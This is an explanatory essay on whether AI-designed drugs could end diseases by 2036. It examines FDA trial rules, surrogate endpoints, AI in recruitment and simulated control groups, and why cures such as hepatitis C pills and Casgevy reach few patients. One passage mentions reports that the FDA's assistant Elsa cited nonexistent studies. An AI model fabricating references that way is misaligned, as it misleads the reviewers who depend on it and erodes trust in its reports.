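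Surrogates also affect which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that about 92% of approvals for blood cancers relied on short-term surrogates, compared with about half for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Even if AI produced good drug candidates for every disease, companies might still neglect diseases with slow endpoints.

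Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that surrogate endpoints are needed most for ageing and diseases such as Alzheimer's, and that AI could help to develop them. But to show that a surrogate predicts survival, researchers need trials that measured both. Transformer points out that AI could find markers that make trials faster, but would have to learn them from trials that run at today's speed. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as an endpoint in osteoporosis. The data existed but were scattered among companies that had little reason to share them, an obstacle that AI could not have removed by itself.

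A surrogate that works for one type of drug can also fail for another. Doctors once gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. A trial in the late 1980s found that the drugs suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths. The more novel an AI-invented drug is, the less researchers can assume that an established surrogate applies to it.

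American policy is not clearly moving in Amodei's direction here. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the agency prefers clinical endpoints "when feasible" in its June draft, and companies must justify using surrogates instead.

### A treatment for one baby

In the fastest recent case, a baby received a gene-editing treatment outside an ordinary trial. KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency, a genetic disorder that stops the liver from clearing ammonia, a poisonous waste product of protein. About half of babies with the disorder die early in infancy. Doctors in Philadelphia and their partners designed a gene editor to correct one letter of his DNA and gave him the first dose in February 2025. OpenAI says development took six months. After three doses, he could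 eat more protein and needed less medicine, though his doctors did not claim to have cured him.

The team could work quickly because it already knew the cause, had an editing method and could deliver the editor to the liver, which readily takes up the particles that carry it. Doctors also knew how the disease usually progresses, so they had something to compare KJ with. Most heart disease, cancer and mental illness meets none of these conditions. But KJ's case is perhaps the best evidence for Amodei's September claim about "most diseases", since thousands of rare diseases come from faults in a single gene.

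Developers cannot run a phase 3 trial for a mutation that only one child has. In February 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on treatments for such cases, called the plausible mechanism framework. A developer has to identify a specific abnormality that clearly causes the disease and make a therapy that acts directly on it, according to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026). The legal standard of proof is the same as for other drugs (*New Frontier*, from the law firm AGG), but developers may meet it with biological evidence and comparisons with untreated patients.

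This is one of several new routes for rare diseases. The FDA had already set out principles of evidence for diseases that affect very few people and have a known genetic cause. Jensen (2026) reports in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* that on 14 October 2026 the agency promised to "reimagine" how it regulates rare-disease treatments. BioSpace's *Busy FDA gives rare disease sector complementary pathways, unanswered questions* reports that experts still find the routes too loosely defined to judge their effect.

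### One trial instead of two

The change that affects most drugs is to the number of large trials the FDA requires. The agency had interpreted the 1962 law requiring proof of a drug's benefit to mean two good trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced that it would normally accept one, supported by other evidence such as data on how the drug works or results from related drugs. Vinay Prasad then headed the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products. The June draft guidance explains how the policy would work.

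The new policy will probably save more money than time, because companies often run the two trials at once. Over half of the drugs approved in 2020 already had only one pivotal trial, according to an analysis cited in Glance's *New FDA policy shifts to single pivotal trial standard for NDAs* (2026).

Relying on a single trial also makes mistakes more likely, especially when few of the tested drugs work. If only a tenth work, more than a fifth of the drugs that pass one trial will be ineffective, compared with about 3% if half work. A second trial would catch nearly all of them. Arnold & Porter report that, under the draft guidance, the FDA may demand stronger results for a drug that seemed unlikely to work and may accept weaker ones where there was good reason to expect success.

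This gives Amodei a partial answer to Teslo, because under such a rule a higher chance of success would shorten trials. If the FDA accepted a 1 in 20 risk that a useless drug passes by luck, instead of the usual 1 in 40, a trial would need about 21% fewer events. The 3.5-year trial of the weaker drug would finish about nine months sooner.

Critics worry about how the FDA will use its discretion. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former senior officials objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports a concern that even one large trial may not reveal all the benefits and risks for conditions such as diabetes and high cholesterol, which affect very large and varied populations.

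### Animal tests and AI at the FDA

Congress ended the legal requirement for animal tests in 2022, and in 2025 the FDA published a plan to phase them out for antibodies and some other drugs. The FDA's June 2026 measures include a more flexible approach to safety studies, meant to spare some companies unnecessary animal tests, according to Arnold & Porter. Amodei wants regulators to go further and decide now what it would take for them to accept AI predictions of whether a drug is toxic. Preclinical testing usually takes about a year, so dropping animal tests could save months for each drug. If the replacement predicted human reactions better than animal tests do, fewer drugs would fail in trials, which would be a larger gain.

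In September the FDA launched a pilot in which drugmakers work with research institutions to start human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The pilot and the June measures are both part of Operation TrialBlazer, a government programme to bring more clinical research to the United States.

The agency has also given its staff an AI assistant, Elsa, which more than 70% of them used by December 2025 (Mendez, 2025, *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees*). The law firm Fox Rothschild's *FDA’s AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes* repeats the FDA's statement that some tasks that took reviewers two or three days now take six minutes, but it also mentions reports that Elsa had cited nonexistent studies. Reviewers who have to check its references will save less time than the FDA's figures imply. In any case,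 faster review can save only part of the roughly ten months that a review takes.

Vacancies at the FDA may cancel out some of the gain. The agency had over 1,000 open jobs in November (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Makary resigned as commissioner earlier in the year, and at the end of November the government named Sara Brenner acting commissioner, after withdrawing its nominee for the permanent post. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that some analysts expect no permanent commissioner before President Trump's term ends. Companies plan trials years ahead, so they may hesitate to rely on draft rules whose main advocates have left.

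### AI in recruitment and simulated patients

AI can already help hospitals find trial participants, which mostly involves comparing medical records with a long list of entry criteria. In a randomised test in Massachusetts, published in 2025, staff screened about 4,500 possible participants for a heart-failure trial, either by hand or with help from a language model. They enrolled 35 people from the AI group and 19 from the other. This is good evidence, but it comes from a single hospital system. Recruitment takes about 16 months on average, so if AI halved that time in each of three successive trials, a drug would reach patients about two years sooner. The gain would be smaller for rare diseases and wherever many trials compete for the same people, because AI cannot increase the number of patients.

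OpenAI cites an estimate that AI tools for designing and running trials could cut their length by more than 20%. OpenAI puts the average length for 2014–2018 at about 90 months, so a 20% cut would save about 18 months. The estimate is a forecast, and so far trials have become longer.

Amodei also hopes simulated patients could replace some of the people in control groups. One method keeps the randomised control group but uses AI to predict how each participant would have fared without the drug. Statisticians then compare the actual result with the prediction, which removes some of the random variation between patients. If the correlation between predictions and results is 0.5, the trial needs about 25% fewer people (the reduction is the square of the correlation). European regulators accepted a version of this method in 2022. It shortens recruitment, but researchers still wait just as long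 for each patient's result.

Replacing the control group altogether is riskier. In the 1990s, women with breast cancer who received very high doses of chemotherapy and a bone-marrow transplant seemed to do much better than earlier patients had. Tens of thousands of women had the treatment before randomised trials found that it did not help them live longer. The women in the first studies had been healthier than the patients doctors compared them with. An AI model trained on records of the earlier patients could easily have made the same mistake, unless the records showed why one group was healthier.

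### How far should regulators go?

About nine million people a year die of ischaemic heart disease, so if a drug could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean some 900,000 more deaths. Amodei argues that regulators assume most drugs don't work and many are unsafe, and that without reform AI will overload them. He does not want "a crop of snake-oil drugs", but for new medicines he worries more about slow regulation than about missed risks.

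*AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, argues for caution. It predicts that companies will press for shorter or smaller trials, and sometimes to skip the ordinary trials of whether a drug works, and it warns against shifting "unresolved risk onto patients". The record also supports the regulators' pessimism, since most candidates still fail and AI-designed drugs have so far done no better than others in phase 2. Until they do better, there is little reason to require less proof for them than for other drugs. Regulators could still write rules now for relaxing the standard later, as Amodei proposes, and the June draft makes a start by considering how likely a drug was to work.

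Cutting administrative delays requires no such compromise. If reforms halved the 42 months that Deep Phenotype assigns to everything except treatment and follow-up, trials and review would take 75 months instead of 96. A drug could then enter phase 1 as late as August 2030, instead of November 2028, and still win approval by Amodei's deadline of November 2036. If the drug also worked so well that treatment and follow-up took a third of the usual time, the total would fall to 39 months, and the drug could enter phase 1 as late as August 2033. Thirty-nine months is still far longer than Amodei's one year, but it would give AI almost five more years to find the drug than the 96-month schedule does.

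## Would an approved cure end a disease?

Approval allows doctors to prescribe a drug, but patients still have to get it. A cure approved in November 2036 would therefore come too late to end a disease by Amodei's deadline. How much earlier it would have to be approved depends partly on what counts as ending a disease.

### Cure, control and eradication

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
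| Treatment | The patient does better, often only while taking it | Insulin for diabetes |
| Cure | The patient no longer has the disease and needs no more treatment | Pills for hepatitis C |
| Control | Cases or deaths in a population fall to a level it accepts, and the work continues | HIV in rich countries |
| Elimination | A country or region has no new cases of its own, but must keep up its guard | Wild polio in the Americas |
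| Eradication | Nobody anywhere catches the disease, so prevention can stop | Smallpox |

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case occurred 181 years later, in Somalia in 1977. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The intensive worldwide campaign began only in 1967 and took about ten years, but smallpox was unusually well suited to eradication. It had no animal host, most people who caught it had an obvious rash, and a single dose of a vaccine that survived tropical heat protected people for years. Polio is harder to eradicate because most infected people have no symptoms. Governments resolved in 1988 to eradicate it by 2000 and were still trying in 2025.

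Doctors had no cure for smallpox at any point in this history. The campaign succeeded by preventing new cases, which a cure may not do. When a disease is neither spreading nor declining,

people who have it ≈ new cases per year × average years each case lasts.

Suppose 100,000 people a year develop a disease and each lives with it for ten years, so a million people have it at any time. A drug that cured everybody one year after they fell ill would reduce that number to 100,000, but 100,000 people would still fall ill every year. Curing an infection also helps prevent new cases, because the patient stops passing it on, but cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease don't spread in this way.

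Taken literally, "relics of the past" means something close to eradication. Cancer and Alzheimer's arise anew as people age, so even perfect prevention would have to continue forever. The 95% fall in cancer cases and deaths that Amodei thought possible is better described as control, because it would still leave about a million new cases a year worldwide, compared with about 20 million now. Few people would object to his wording if that happened, but it would require getting prevention and treatment to nearly everyone.

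### Hepatitis C

Hepatitis C is a virus that slowly damages the liver and can cause severe scarring and cancer. In late 2013 and early 2014, American and European regulators approved the first treatments without interferon, an older drug with harsh side effects. According to WHO's *Hepatitis C* (2026), today's pills cure more than 95% of patients, usually within 8 to 12 weeks and with few if any side effects. AI is unlikely to design a much better drug.

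Yet about 47 million people still have the infection, and about 239,000 died from it in 2024. The WHO estimates that 68 million people had it at some time between 2015 and 2024, although the true figure could be anywhere from 46 million to 103 million. About 24 million of them knew they had it, and 13 million had taken the pills by the end of 2024. The share cured is therefore roughly

share diagnosed × share of those treated × cure rate = 0.35 × 0.54 × 0.95 ≈ 18%.

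A pill that never failed would raise this to only 19%. Treating everyone diagnosed would raise it to 34%. Diagnosing everyone would raise it to 51%, even if the share of diagnosed people who get treated stayed the same.

Diagnosis is the largest gap because the infection often causes no symptoms for decades. Testing also usually takes two steps, one for antibodies and another to confirm that the virus is still there. AASLD's *HepC FAQ* (2025), from an association of American liver specialists, describes a newer rapid test that lets a clinic test and treat someone in one visit.

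The American company Gilead charged $84,000 for a 12-week course of its first hepatitis C pill in 2013, while a course of generic pills now costs less than $50 in many poorer countries. American prices can still reach tens of thousands of dollars, according to Roll Call's *Immigration debate, upfront costs are hurdles for hepatitis C bill* (2026), and insurers, prisons and state health programmes have restricted treatment to save money. Some have paid only for patients who already had advanced liver scarring or had stayed off drugs and alcohol for a time, according to Highleyman's *House Members Introduce Bipartisan Cure Hepatitis C Act* (2026). Perhaps half of infected Americans know they have the virus, and a third of those get timely treatment, or about one in six of everyone infected.

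But cheap pills haven't been enough elsewhere either. WHO's *Efforts to eliminate hepatitis delivers gains but more action needed* (2026) also lists stigma, weak health systems and unequal access to care as obstacles. People who inject drugs account for 44% of new hepatitis C infections, and many of them have reasons to avoid clinics. There is no vaccine, and a cured patient can catch the virus again.

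Still, the number of people living with the infection fell by 20% between 2015 and 2024, mainly because of the pills, according to WHO's *Global hepatitis report 2026* (2026). Deaths fell by 12% and new infections by 8%. The WHO's targets for 2030 are reductions of 65% in deaths from viral hepatitis and 80% in new hepatitis C infections. If the number of infected people keeps falling at the same rate, it won't halve from its 2024 level until about 2052.

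Some countries have done far better with the same drugs. Egypt, which once had one of the world's highest infection rates, tested nearly 50 million adults in about seven months in 2018 and 2019 and offered free treatment with cheap generic pills. The WHO also cites Georgia, Rwanda and the United Kingdom as evidence that a country can end hepatitis as a public health problem. These countries did better mostly because of money and organisation, so the slow global decline is not inevitable.

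### Casgevy

Casgevy, the gene-editing treatment that Leiden's company sells for sickle-cell disease, is much harder to deliver than a pill. In sickle-cell disease, faulty haemoglobin makes red blood cells stiff and crescent-shaped, and they block blood vessels, causing severe pain and organ damage. British regulators approved Casgevy on 16 November 2023, and the FDA approved it on 8 December. Casgevy also treats beta thalassaemia, a related disorder whose worst form requires regular blood transfusions.

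Casgevy edits DNA so that the body again makes fetal haemoglobin, a healthy form that it normally stops making after birth. It does not repair the faulty gene, which is elsewhere in the DNA. In the main sickle-cell trial, 29 of the 31 patients whom doctors had followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. This may be a cure for many patients, though nobody yet knows whether it lasts a lifetime. Their children can still inherit the disease, because the treatment edits only blood-forming cells.

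The treatment is long and demanding for patients. Doctors give them a drug that moves stem cells from the bone marrow into the blood, then use a machine to filter the cells out over several days, often in more than one round. A factory edits and tests the cells, which can take up to six months. The patient then has chemotherapy, which can cause infertility, to destroy the stem cells left in the marrow. Doctors return the edited cells through a drip, and the patient usually spends four to six weeks recovering in hospital.

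Casgevy's list price in the United States is $2.2 million. Vertex (2026) reported that 64 people received it in 2025 and that it brought in $116 million that year, or about $1.8 million per person. About 69 people had been treated by the end of 2025, based on the 39 treated between the launch and the developers' November 2025 report (CRISPR Therapeutics, 2025) and the 30 Vertex counted in the last quarter.

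Sales have grown quickly since then. CRISPR Therapeutics (2026) reported $76 million for the second quarter of 2026, up 78% on the first, and The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics posts $99m CASGEVY quarter as pipeline advances* (2026) reported $99 million for the third. At $1.8 million per patient, sales in the first nine months of 2026 suggest that about 120 more people were treated, bringing the total to about 190 by the end of September. Vertex estimates that more than 60,000 patients are eligible, so about 0.3% of them have been treated almost three years after the first approval.

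At the latest rate of about 220 people a year, treating all 60,000 would take more than 270 years. If the number treated each year kept doubling, it would take a little over eight. Some increase is already on the way, because patients wait months between giving their cells and getting them back. By November 2025, about 165 people had completed their first cell collection, four times as many as had been treated. But each patient needs a hospital that can perform transplants, and few medical services double every year for eight years.

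The $2.2 million price may be less of an obstacle for American patients than it seems, since Vertex says about 90% of them have insurance or public programmes that will pay. Price matters far more in other countries. The figure of 60,000 covers only patients with severe disease in the countries that had approved Casgevy by February, all in North America, Europe and the Middle East. About 7.7 million people worldwide have sickle-cell disease, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, where $1.8 million would pay for a great deal of other care.

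### What AI could make easier

AI could help find people who don't know they are ill. Egypt found its hepatitis C patients by testing nearly everyone. If 1% of a million people had the disease, testing everyone would find 10,000 cases, or one for every 100 tests. If a model could use medical records to pick out the 100,000 people at highest risk, and half of all cases were among them, clinics would find 5,000 cases, or one for every 20 tests. That would help a health service with little money, but it would miss the other half of cases, probably especially those among people with no medical records.

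A simpler drug would probably do more for sickle-cell disease. Vertex is working on a gentler alternative to the chemotherapy, but has not yet tested it in people. CRISPR Therapeutics is trying to edit stem cells inside the body, using tiny fatty particles to carry the editor. If that worked, an injection or drip might replace the cell collection, the custom manufacturing and the chemotherapy. AI is good at designing molecules, which could be very useful here. But the new treatment would need its own trials. If it entered phase 1 in 2028 and took the usual eight years, it would arrive in 2036.

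Cheaper manufacturing would help less with hepatitis C, because the pills are already cheap to make. The American price depends on patents and on who negotiates with the manufacturers. Louisiana, Washington state and Australia have paid a fixed fee for as many courses of treatment as they need, so they have no financial reason to ration it. A bill in Congress would do the same nationally and pay for testing. Roll Call reports that the bill would initially cost about $10 billion and that the Congressional Budget Office expects it to save $6.6 billion over ten years by preventing liver failure, cancer and transplants.

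The Senate version, introduced in 2025, had not had a hearing by July 2026, even though its main sponsor, Bill Cassidy, is a liver specialist who chairs the Senate's health committee. One obstacle was a clause excluding undocumented immigrants. The House version, introduced that month with support from both parties, leaves the clause out. The Senate bill stalled even though the existing estimate of the savings was already favourable, so a more accurate estimate from better AI might not help it pass.

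In his 2024 essay, Amodei was perhaps more hopeful about distributing medicines than about any other way AI might help poor countries, and he cited the smallpox campaign as a precedent. He expected AI to improve the models that guide such campaigns and the logistics of delivery, which would help where a government already wants to run a campaign. He was less sure that AI could overcome corruption or weak institutions, which are closer to the reasons the WHO gives for untreated hepatitis.

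### When new medicines spread quickly

Optimists can point to much faster examples. About 56% of the world's population had received at least one dose of a Covid vaccine within a year of the first vaccinations outside trials. By one estimate, the vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in that year. The new obesity drugs have also spread quickly, despite high prices and patchy insurance cover. The FDA approved Wegovy for weight loss in June 2021. By November 2025, about one in eight American adults said in polling by the health research group KFF that they were taking a drug of this type, for weight or another condition such as diabetes.

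These cases show that new treatments don't always reach as few people as the hepatitis C cures and Casgevy have. But the Covid vaccines and obesity drugs had advantages that many cures would lack. Nobody needed a diagnosis to get a Covid vaccine, and governments bought the doses in advance and gave them away. People who are overweight generally know it, and many asked their doctors for the new drugs. Even so, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a Covid vaccine by the end of 2021. Neither product ended its disease. Covid still circulates, and most people who stop taking an obesity drug regain much of the weight.

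A cure for cancer would probably spread quickly in rich countries, at least if it were a pill. Most patients with advanced cancer know they have it, want treatment urgently and already see a specialist. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's would spread more slowly, as the hepatitis C pills have, because doctors would have to find people years before they had symptoms. Stigma keeps many people with mental illness from seeking existing treatments.

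Heart disease is the clearest example of a disease that persists despite effective drugs. High blood pressure is one of its main causes, and doctors have had effective pills for it since the 1950s, many of which now cost a few cents a day. The WHO estimates that 1.4 billion adults have high blood pressure and that only about one in five have it under control.
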